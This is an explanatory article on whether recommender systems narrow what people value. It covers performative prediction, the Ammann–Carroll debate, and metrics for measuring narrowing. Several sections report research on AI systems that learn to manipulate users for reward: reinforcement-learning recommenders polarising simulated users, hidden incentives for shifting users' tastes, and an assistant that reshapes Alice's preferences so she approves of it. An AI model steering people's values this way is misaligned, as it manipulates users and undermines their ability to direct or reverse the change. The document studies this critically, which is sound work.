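# Preventing recommender systems from narrowing what people value: design measures, oversight and regulation

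## How a system that predicts people can change what they want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees, such as posts in a social feed, the next video to play automatically, or songs in an automatic playlist. Platforms use these systems because their catalogues are far too large for anyone to look through. Most of the systems predict how a particular person will respond to each item and put the items with the most favourable predictions first. The predictions are based mainly on engagement signals, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommended items make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on modern platforms.

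What people see can change what they like and care about, so software that picks items by predicted taste may change that taste. One worry is value narrowing, a loss of range or subtlety in what a person or a population cares about. Engineers have proposed changes to how recommenders rank items, and the European Union now requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create. Which changes would work depends on how the narrowing happens, and researchers disagree about that.

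### How a feed is built

X, formerly Twitter, is an unusually open example. Its engineers released the code behind the "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The accompanying documentation describes the feed's main stages.

The software first gathers candidate posts, because it cannot score every post on the platform for every visit. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from a retrieval model that searches everyone else's posts. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the usual way to run such a search. One neural network represents the user as a list of numbers, another represents each item as a list of the same length, and the system fetches the items whose lists most closely match the user's.

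Another model then predicts how the user will respond. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to estimate the probability that the user will engage with a post in each of several ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get one score. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 and ranks lower, although the user is twice as likely to like it. By choosing the weights, a platform therefore decides which responses count as success.

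People's responses to the feed then become data for the next round of training. These data are skewed because people can only click on posts they were shown, so a missing click may reflect lack of exposure as easily as lack of interest. Posts in the top slots also draw attention whatever their content. If the system guesses early on that someone likes football, it puts football at the top of the feed, the person clicks on some of it, and the clicks confirm the guess.

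### Predictions that change their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this loop a mathematical form. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whereas performative prediction lets the source shift with the deployed model.

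Their toy example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same effect can be shown with a viewer who is offered cooking and history videos. Suppose the viewer watches 70% of the cooking videos and 30% of the history videos when the system favours neither, and that a forecast above or below 50% moves the actual rate in the same direction by a quarter of the forecast's distance from 50%. A model fitted to the original data forecasts 70% for cooking, which lifts the actual rate to 75%. After the firm retrains on the new data, the forecast becomes 75% and the rate rises to about 76%. Without anyone planning it, further rounds of retraining bring forecast and behaviour into agreement at about 77% for cooking and 23% for history.

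If the firm chooses its forecast to minimize average squared error after deployment, taking the viewer's reaction into account, its best choice is to forecast 90% for cooking. The cooking rate then rises to 80% and the history rate falls to 20%. Although this forecast is ten points too high, its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for a forecast of 77% that matches the resulting rate. The error is lower because a viewer with an 80/20 split is easier to predict than one with a 77/23 split.

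*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares the point at which retraining no longer changes a model to an echo chamber. The incoming data give no reason to change the model, even though a different one might do better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions influence the data, and that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a recommender has not changed its users' tastes.

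In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) distinguish ex-ante optimisation, where a firm fits its model to data it already holds, from ex-post optimisation, where it selects a model by its results after deployment, including any change the model causes in people. They count A/B testing as ex-post. Large platforms routinely run these tests, in which they give two versions of their software to two random groups of users and keep the version that does better.

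How much a firm can gain by steering people, over and above learning about them, depends on what Hardt and colleagues call its performative power:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) · Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ], with the sum running over every person u in U

Here U is the set of people on the platform and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm. z(u) is what a person does now, say the minutes a week they spend on one genre of video, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do if the firm made change f. dist measures the gap between the two, and E averages over chance. The formula gives the largest average gap across all these people that any change in F could produce ("sup", short for supremum, means roughly "largest"). If the change with the largest effect would shift people's viewing of the genre by an average of six minutes a week, the firm's performative power over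 that genre is six minutes.

When a firm has no power to change its users' behaviour (P is zero), it can do no better than learn from the data it has. In the simple market model that Hardt and colleagues analyse, monopoly and personalisation raise P, while competition between two firms with perfectly interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Few social platforms are interchangeable in this way, because users who leave cannot take their friends and history with them.

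Investigators can also measure a lower bound on the quantity, because it must be at least as large as any one change they can observe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work through a case from web search. Experiments found that consistently ranking a site lower could cut clicks on the top result by as much as 66%. Using assumptions about how much of a shopping site's traffic arrives through Google and how often the site ranks near the top, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of that traffic. This estimate is about clicks, and applying it to what people value takes a further argument.

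### Ammann's argument that values drift towards simplicity

In the series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann examines how AI systems might change human values in ways they should not, or block changes that ought to happen. She starts from the premise that human values are malleable. People acquire and revise them over a lifetime, partly in response to what they encounter. If values were fixed, a recommender could affect how people spend their time but not what they care about.

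A predictor with enough reach has performative power, meaning that it affects what it predicts. When it predicts what people want, it comes to influence what they want. Ammann concedes that a change in behaviour need not be wholly a change in values, but she thinks it will typically include a non-trivial change in values.

Steering could move people's values in any direction, but Ammann argues that commercial incentives push it towards simplicity. A firm under pressure to cut costs and raise profits can make money from behaviour it can predict, for example by selling advertising based on it, so its steering will tend to make behaviour more predictable. She concludes that, without corrective measures, values come under pressure to become simpler, more alike or more polarised. She also regards such a change as illegitimate, because the people affected have little ability to direct or correct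 it.

Her example is an AI assistant that has to guess what a person would like to eat. Guessing is hard while the person enjoys trying unfamiliar dishes, so the assistant's measured performance would improve if the person's tastes narrowed until they always asked for a burger and fries. This could happen even if the assistant's designer meant no harm and never noticed the change.

Independent theoretical work supports the commercial step. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, start from the standard breakdown of prediction error into random noise, the model's systematic bias, and its instability from one set of training data to another. Data scientists normally work on the model and take people's behaviour as given, but a platform that can nudge its users can also push their behaviour towards the forecast. Platforms that sell predictions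 to advertisers or insurers have a motive to do this because they earn more when the predictions come true, and users may become more predictable and more alike as a result. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence of firms doing this. They contribute a notation for studying what would happen if firms did.

The weakest part of Ammann's argument seems to be its last step, from predictable behaviour to simpler values. Someone who reads a long essay on a new subject every Sunday is quite easy to predict, yet their interests have not narrowed. A system puts pressure on the choice of subject if it has to predict the exact item, but not if it only has to predict that the person will read an essay.

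### Carroll's objection, and where Ammann puts the pressure

Micah Carroll, who has studied preference change in recommender systems at Berkeley, disputed the argument in a comment on Ammann's post. He thinks it is a misconception that recommenders will try to make people more predictable. A system could conceivably benefit from making someone's tastes less stable, as long as those tastes stay within a range where it gets a high reward for almost any recommendation.

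He added that most recommender systems are myopic. They select the item the user is most likely to engage with right now, without accounting for what the user will be like next month. Clickbait may be the best way to get the next click but make the user harder to predict afterwards.

Carroll mainly distinguishes accidental side effects from incentivised influence. Television had an accidental side effect when it changed how people spend their evenings, because no optimiser planned the change. He puts most of the known homogenisation, such as recommenders' tendency to favour what is already popular, in the same category. Influence is incentivised when it helps the system achieve its objective and training therefore favours it. That requires something like planning, typically through reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose actions for the reward that accumulates over many steps.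 Carroll thinks sequential decision-making is a cleaner way to analyse the problem than performative power, which he considers more a matter for policy and market design.

Simulations support his point about the difference planning makes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched the polarised view then succeeded more reliably. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared planning and myopic recommenders on the same simulated population. Both drove preferences to a single spot, the myopic system to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted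 shift, the planning system was 35% worse than the myopic one, which was 40% worse than a system trained with a penalty for shifting preferences. Both studies built preference change into their simulated users, so they show what recommenders trained this way would learn to do if real people react as the simulated users did, but they cannot show how strongly real people react.

The second study also limits how much comfort anyone should take from myopia, since the accidental effect was smaller and still considerable.

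In her reply, Ammann accepted much of this, including that present recommenders are myopic in Carroll's sense and that the pressure towards predictability comes from both performative prediction and economic logic. But she argued that whether an influence counts as a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimiser. Homogenisation may be an accident if the boundary includes only the model, but the firm that trains, tests and replaces the model is also optimising, and so, more loosely, is the market around it. She noted that people inside this process also push against homogenisation, with varying success. Her larger worry is an economy that hands more and more decisions to AI systems, where no single model plans the influence but the whole system behaves as if something had planned it.

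*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates Ammann's point about boundaries with an experiment. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second incentive hidden when it is present but the learning algorithm doesn't act on it, as is usually the case with a myopic learner. They added an outer loop that trained many recommenders in parallel and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, without changing the performance measure. In a simulated news feed, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with the outer loop than without it.

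A firm that tries several rankers on live users and keeps the one that retains them best is running roughly this kind of loop. The comparison is loose, because A/B tests usually compare a handful of versions and people review the results before anything ships. But the selection does depend on effects that the myopic model inside it doesn't take into account, and *ex-post optimisation* is the accurate term for it. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes industrial work as driven by gains in revenue, engagement or system efficiency. None of these is predictability as such, so Carroll's doubt about the direction of the pressure remains.

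### How short-sighted deployed systems are now

Recent descriptions mostly support the claim that recommenders are myopic. X's feed ranks each post by how users are predicted to respond to it. De Pasquale and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning methods for recommendation largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes immediate signals, such as clicks, as the typical target.

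There are large exceptions, however. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, also runs the app Kwai. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system trained for the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator served 20% of users of Kwai's live-streaming feed, more than 20 million people, from July to October 2024, with revenue as its target. In November and December, a test on Kuaishou's short-video feed, again with 20% of users, raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers even a retention gain of that size highly significant at its scale.

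Other systems look only a short way ahead. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning recommender that plans within one session on a video platform. In a live test on 40 million users, it produced 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds than a greedy one-step baseline. Pinterest, where people save images to collections, has trained its ranking model to predict whether a user will return to a saved image within one day or seven. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that return clicks rose by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. The model makes a single prediction and does no planning, but it rewards items for return visits up to a week later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes later Pinterest tests of rewards for longer-term engagement on the home feed, which ran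 for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning can optimise for long-term reward or only for the immediate reward from each item, so judging their incentives requires knowing what the reward is and the period over which it accumulates. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one system that uses the technique, Kuaishou's OneRec, which replaces the usual chain of retrieval and ranking with a single generative model and handled a quarter of the queries on the company's main apps by mid-2025.

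On this evidence, most recommender systems probably still use one-step prediction, but tens of millions of people have already used feeds with a longer horizon. Firms choose what to publish, so the true share of longer-horizon systems is unknown. The published gains are also weak evidence about whether feeds change people's values, because watch time and retention look the same whether a feed has served a person's tastes or replaced them.

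### Why a side effect and an incentive need different remedies

Suppose an auditor finds that listeners on a music service have drifted towards fewer genres. If the drift is a side effect of one-step ranking, it does not itself increase the system's reward. Designers can counter it directly by correcting for lopsided data or putting more variety in the playlists, though they will lose some immediate plays. If the drift is incentivised, the system scores better on its objective when listeners' tastes are narrower, and further training will tend to produce the same result by another route after designers block the first. The remedy then has to change the reward, the period over which the system collects it, or the process that selects one system over another.

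Making a planning recommender myopic removes its incentive to steer users' preferences but does not stop accidental drift. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. If Ammann is right about the firm, choosing a myopic model because it won a two-month retention test also favours models that influence users in profitable ways. An auditor who inspected only the model's training objective would miss this selection effect.

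## Deciding which changes in values count as harm

People's tastes and values also change for the better through what they read, watch and hear, so anyone correcting a recommender first needs a way to tell harmful changes from welcome ones. A rule against all influence would stop a music service from introducing listeners to jazz. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested judging a change by the process that produced it, by what would have happened without the system, by whether the person approves of the result, or by whether the system exploits a conflict within the person.

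A listener might play songs from a dozen genres on a streaming service in January and almost nothing but techno by December. Her listening history doesn't show whether this change was harmful. She may have fallen in love with techno, or she may have stopped choosing and let the automatic playlist run.

### Whether the person could direct the change

Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standard by which the person would judge it. In January, Maya might think a year of techno sounds dreary, but by December she might consider it her best year of listening, and it is unclear which judgment should count. An outsider can still ask how far Maya determined the change herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

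Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something in the music and spends weeks listening attentively, free to give up at any point. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley, whose case is closest to Maya's, had no view on jazz until a recommender showed them a stream of videos about its joys, and was obsessed within weeks. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, commercial incentives shaped the algorithm, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to change course.

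For Maya, the process test depends on facts that aren't in her listening record. The change looks legitimate if she went looking for techno, or if she could easily have asked for other genres and didn't. It looks illegitimate if skipping songs made no difference and she had no way to reset her profile.

However, very little of anyone's taste comes from a project as deliberate as Daniel's. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points to moral education and public health work on smoking as cases where institutions shape preferences on purpose, often with good reason. Children do not direct their own upbringing, but most people would not call the resulting values illegitimate for that reason alone.

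The test also excludes some changes that the person would welcome. One reader compared these changes to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann conceded that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but she thinks giving up the criterion risks much worse. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she also objects to blocking legitimate changes, so a recommender that held Maya to her January tastes could wrong her as well.

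### Whether it would have happened anyway

An engineer may prefer not to judge self-direction, and instead compare how Maya's tastes changed with how they would have changed over the same year without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues, in a 2022 study, called the change without a recommender the natural preference shift. They proposed using a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in for having none. If Maya would have ended up with techno anyway, perhaps because she started going to clubs with new friends, the recommender did not cause the narrowing, but if she would still have been playing eight genres, it probably did.

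This separates the system's effect from the effects of age, friends and fashion, and designers can use it to set a penalty in training. As a test of harm, though, it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Suppose the service introduced Maya to a kind of music that she would never have found alone and now treasures. Her tastes have departed from the baseline just as they would have if the service had worn her down, so forbidding all departures would block the good change along with the bad one. Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe shifts is likely to be incomplete and that their method will penalise some harmless systems. They recommend treating a large departure as a reason to investigate.

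The opposite error is to miss a harm because it would have happened without the recommender too. If Maya's friends would have mocked her until she gave up every other genre, her tastes would have narrowed in the same way without the recommender, so the test doesn't count the narrowing as harm.

The baseline is also hard to choose. A year of songs picked at random from a catalogue of millions would be very unlike how people normally listen. A chronological list of new releases would favour the labels that release the most, and a radio station's playlist would reflect its programmers' tastes. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that systems which structure interaction are never neutral. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding which influences on a person count as normal.

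### Whether the person approves of the desire

Another option is to ask Maya whether she endorses the change. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting to hear the next techno track, and second-order desires, or desires about what to want. A smoker who longs for a cigarette but wishes she didn't has a first-order desire that conflicts with a second-order one. Maya's change passes the endorsement test if she is glad to have become a techno fan, and fails if she wishes she still cared about folk music.

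Behaviour alone can't show which changes in values count as harm. Brown imagines someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos, may have been drawn in despite thinking them a waste of time, may have watched out of hatred, or may have been talking to his spouse and not watching. A recommender that relies mainly on such signals cannot tell these cases apart, and Brown argues that it therefore frustrates second-order desires (desires about what to want) by design.

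Brown also sees a benefit in something that would count as interference under a strict counterfactual test. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted a question about her sexuality, which she then answered for herself. She might never have considered it if she had limited her feeds to what she asked for.

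The main weakness of this test is that a system can produce the approval that is supposed to justify its influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her later satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant changed her, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

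The worry has some experimental support. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgements in a chosen direction, and that the shift persisted. A chatbot arguing a case influences people much more directly than a playlist does, so recommenders may not have as strong an effect.

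One could discount such approval and ask what Maya would endorse if she were fully informed and unbiased. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that these "laundered" preferences depend on outside judgements about what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice. They would rather model people's values together with the reasons behind them, which could help distinguish a considered change from drift under pressure. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

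People can reflect honestly and still start from a false premise. Brown describes Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed is full of content for conservative Muslim women. Farah infers from this that she behaves like a conservative, and she limits contact with her relatives, but she may be seeing the content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Some preferences also form only when somebody asks about them, so a survey may partly create the endorsement it records.

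### Whether the system feeds an impulse

People often keep habits they disapprove of. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item in front of it, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Once the session has started, any item that appeals to the impulsive self carries the user straight on to the next one, and the reflective self can leave only after an item that lacks this appeal. The expected benefit to the reflective self, S, and the expected number of items in a session, T, are:

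S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, and q is the probability that the reflective self still wants more after each item. The probability that an item hooks the impulsive self is p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after she has had enough. If S is negative, she doesn't open the app.

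In an invented example, W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, so Maya's reflective self wants ten songs on average.

| Moreishness (p) | Average songs per session (T) | Benefit to the reflective self (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |

Just above p = 0.909, the benefit turns negative and Maya abruptly quits. Until then, the service sees only rising engagement. It could also have reached an average of 19 songs by offering music she tired of more slowly, with q at about 0.947 and no moreishness, and her benefit would then have been 19 instead of 1. The service cannot distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

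The platform in the model causes this problem even though it wants to make its users happy, because it assumes that their behaviour reveals their preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a fair guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable to the user. When the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short one would have been enough.

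An experiment that Brown cites provides evidence of such inner conflict outside the model. In the study, by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 78% of participants set binding limits on their own phone use and kept them through the final weeks, without being paid to.

In the model, the p, q and v of a mixed feed are weighted averages of its genres' values. If techno has a p of 0.9 and the rest of Maya's music 0.3, an even mix has 0.6. Moving her entirely to techno would lengthen her sessions even if she valued it no more than the rest. By this test, her narrowing is harmful if techno crowded out the other genres because it was more moreish. But in another of the paper's examples, more moreish content is also more valuable, and users benefit from it up to a point.

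Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self has the person's real preferences, and they hold those preferences fixed, so their model can detect overuse but not a change in values. It would flag Maya if she listened for too long, even across twelve genres, but not if her reflective self had come to want only techno. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses a rubric for human values that does not count regretting an action because it turned out badly as regretting the values one has adopted. Similarly, Maya may regret staying up until two in the morning without regretting her taste for techno.

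### Why no single objective settles it

These tests differ largely in which version of Maya they treat as the authority. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized this problem by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts in steps. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with some probability, and collects a reward R(s, a, s′). They added the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so two versions of a person can rate the same event differently. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

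In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but, once converted, rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

Maya's case can have the same structure, with a techno playlist instead of the conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a designer might choose and found a flaw in each.

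| Objective | How it evaluates Maya's year | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each week by that week's Maya | It can pay to change her early and collect better ratings later |
| Final reward | The whole year by December's Maya | Her earlier objections carry no weight, so any means of winning her over can pay |
| Initial reward | The whole year by January's Maya | It can lock in her January tastes, or satisfy them at the price of later misery |
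| Natural shifts reward | By the Maya who would have existed without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on that path and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each week by that week's Maya, provided her tastes develop as they would have without the system | Often the only acceptable policy is to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Each week by that week's Maya, ignoring later weeks | It can still reward influence such as clickbait, and the system is less capable |
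| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody must choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every Maya the system could produce must find the result at least as good as inaction | If the Mayas disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning with clicks as the reward come closest to the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple class of cases with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second state cannot return to the first. They prove that the real-time objective then favours changing the person if the changed person would give higher ratings in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

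The initial-reward objective can keep people in lives they hate, though it looks safer because the system gains nothing by changing Maya's values so that she later approves of its choices. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

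Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, mostly on toy examples, and say only that a definitive notion of optimality may not exist, which doesn't prove that every possible objective must fail. But they gave the system full knowledge of the person's reward functions, so better data about users would not remove the difficulty. They also show that retelling an example with the same numbers can make objectionable influence look welcome. An auditor therefore can't judge Maya's case from the mathematics without knowing what happened to her. Their formalism also has no direct way for a person to say which kinds of influence she accepts, which matters to both Ammann and Brown. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of what is optimal.

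### What a working standard would have to specify

A regulator needs a standard that is less ambitious than an ideal objective. It would have to specify what kind of change the standard covers and over what period, since a month of listening to techno while training for a marathon is not a change in what Maya cares about. It would also have to specify whether the standard protects individuals or populations. If a million listeners move to the same genre, each may pass every test above even though the population's tastes have become much less varied.

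A test that compares people's values with a baseline would need to name the baseline, such as the same service without personalisation, and state what a departure from it proves. The test should be used to establish that the recommender contributed to a change, leaving open whether the change was harmful. Similarly, the rubric in *Who's in Charge?* counts a distortion of someone's values only if the chatbot's influence produced it, and excludes changes that come from friends, therapy or a religious community.

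Process is the part that a regulator can most easily turn into duties. It includes whether Maya could see that her playlists were narrowing, object, and get her old range back. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has to shape preferences, the stricter the requirements its operator should meet for reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility, opportunities to contest the influence, and independent measures of well-being. A system that plans how to retain users over months would then face stricter requirements than one that picks the next song.

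The standard would have to specify who asks people whether they endorse a change, when, and with what information. Asking Maya only in December favours whatever the system has produced. It would be better for someone other than the platform to ask her at the start and end of the year, and to tell her accurately why the system recommended what she heard. The chatbot rubric counts a changed view as genuine learning if the person has thought it through and feels that it represents her own values. The same criterion could apply to recommenders.

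That leaves the cases where January's Maya and December's Maya disagree. A regulator who decides these cases by declaring broad taste better than narrow has chosen a privileged reward and can be accused of paternalism. Reversibility seems a better test because it doesn't require choosing between them, though it helps little if December's Maya never wants to go back. The standard would therefore also need to assign the burden of proof. One defensible rule would require the firm to justify the change if its system gained from Maya's narrowing and she had no practical way to notice or undo it, even if she now says she is happy.

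## Measuring whether a recommender narrows its users

Maya's listening record may show that techno filled more of her time each month without showing why. The service may have offered her little else, she may have kept picking techno from a varied selection, or she may have stopped caring about other music. Exposure, choice and values can each narrow without the others, and it is easy to mistake a measure of one for a measure of another.

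### Which data can show which kind of narrowing

Exposure is what the system shows a person. Measuring it requires a record of everything shown, including items they scrolled past, and usually only the platform has that record. Outsiders can sometimes rebuild part of it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid some participants in an experiment on X to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feeds.

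Choice is what the person then picks. Play counts, purchases and viewing times record these choices, but people can pick only from what they see or think to search for. It helps to separate the songs Maya played because the service suggested them from those she looked up herself. If techno takes over only her automatic playlists, the service's selection has probably changed more than her own.

Values are the hardest of these to measure. Someone has to ask Maya more than once what she cares about, and compare her answers with what she does where the recommender has little influence, such as which concerts she pays to attend. Another test is to give her an unpersonalised catalogue for a few weeks. If she goes back to folk and jazz, the feed had narrowed her choices but probably not her tastes. If she still plays only techno, her tastes may well have changed, although habit could partly explain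 her choices. Even then, a narrower taste in music doesn't mean she cares about fewer things in life.

### Putting a number on range

The usual measure of range is entropy, which is high when a person's attention is spread evenly over many categories and low when it is concentrated in a few:

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of viewing that goes to topic i, and the sum runs over all topics. If someone divides their viewing evenly over four topics, each topic contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the main topic contributes about 0.36 and the others about 0.33 each, for a total of about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of topics, which is the number of equally watched topics that would produce the same entropy. It is 4 for the first viewer and about 2.6 for the second.

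Many researchers use the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every topic gets the same attention and approaches 1 when one topic out of many gets everything. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, calculate it for each person as

G = Σ Σ |w(i) − w(j)| / (2 · d² · m)

where w(i) is how often the person consumed item i, d is the number of different items they consumed, m is the average number of times they consumed each one, and the double sum runs over all pairs of items. Because d counts only items the person has consumed, the coefficient ignores anything they have given up completely. The table compares this version with one that counts all four topics.

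| Viewing shares | Entropy (bits) | Effective topics | Gini over all four topics | Gini over topics watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10% | 1.36 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A viewer who drops three of four topics gets the same score in the last column as one who watches all four equally. An auditor who applied that version of the measure to genres would score Maya's listening as perfectly even after she had switched entirely to techno.

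The result also depends on the choice of categories. Maya's year looks narrow if techno is one category, but varied if the auditor splits it into a dozen subgenres. Entropy treats any two categories as equally different, so replacing folk with a second kind of techno leaves it unchanged. Auditors should therefore fix their categories before they look at the data and report results at more than one level of detail. No choice of categories will capture a loss of subtlety, such as when someone who used to follow the arguments about a policy now follows only which side is winning.

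The same formula works for exposure. Gauthier and colleagues sorted the posts in X's feeds by the type of account that wrote them. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11.3% in the algorithmic feed, while entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6% and political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%. Official and other accounts made up the rest. The entropy of these shares is about 1.92 bits for the chronological feed and 1.79 for the algorithmic one, or 3.8 and 3.4 effective types of account. That is a modest narrowing, but these figures pool all the participants' feeds, so any one person's feed may have narrowed more or less.

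### When individuals and the population move in opposite directions

Suppose a platform has four users who each divide their time evenly among the same four topics. The entropy of each user's viewing is 2 bits, and so is the entropy of their combined viewing. If the recommender leads each user to watch only one topic, and a different one for each, individual entropy falls to 0 bits while combined entropy stays at 2. Now suppose the platform starts with those four specialists and leads them all to split their time evenly between cooking and football. Individual entropy rises from 0 bits to 1, and combined entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. A regulator who measured only combined entropy would miss the first harm, and one who measured only individual entropy would count the second as an improvement.

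An experiment on Spotify found a pattern close to the first case. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues tested podcast recommendations on about 900,000 users in seventeen countries. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of similar demographics, and the treatment group saw ten that a model had picked based partly on their music listening. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90% on average. It made the average user's podcasts 11.51% less diverse, but the podcasts of all users taken together became 5.96% more diverse, as users' listening became less alike.

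This is good causal evidence that personalisation can narrow choice, because the experiment assigned the lists at random. Holtz and colleagues also report an effect on "organic" listening, meaning podcasts that people found without the recommendations, so the change went beyond the list. But they compared a personalised list with a list of popular podcasts, which tend to cover a mixture of subjects. A personalised list could narrow listening relative to that mixture just by matching the interests people already had.

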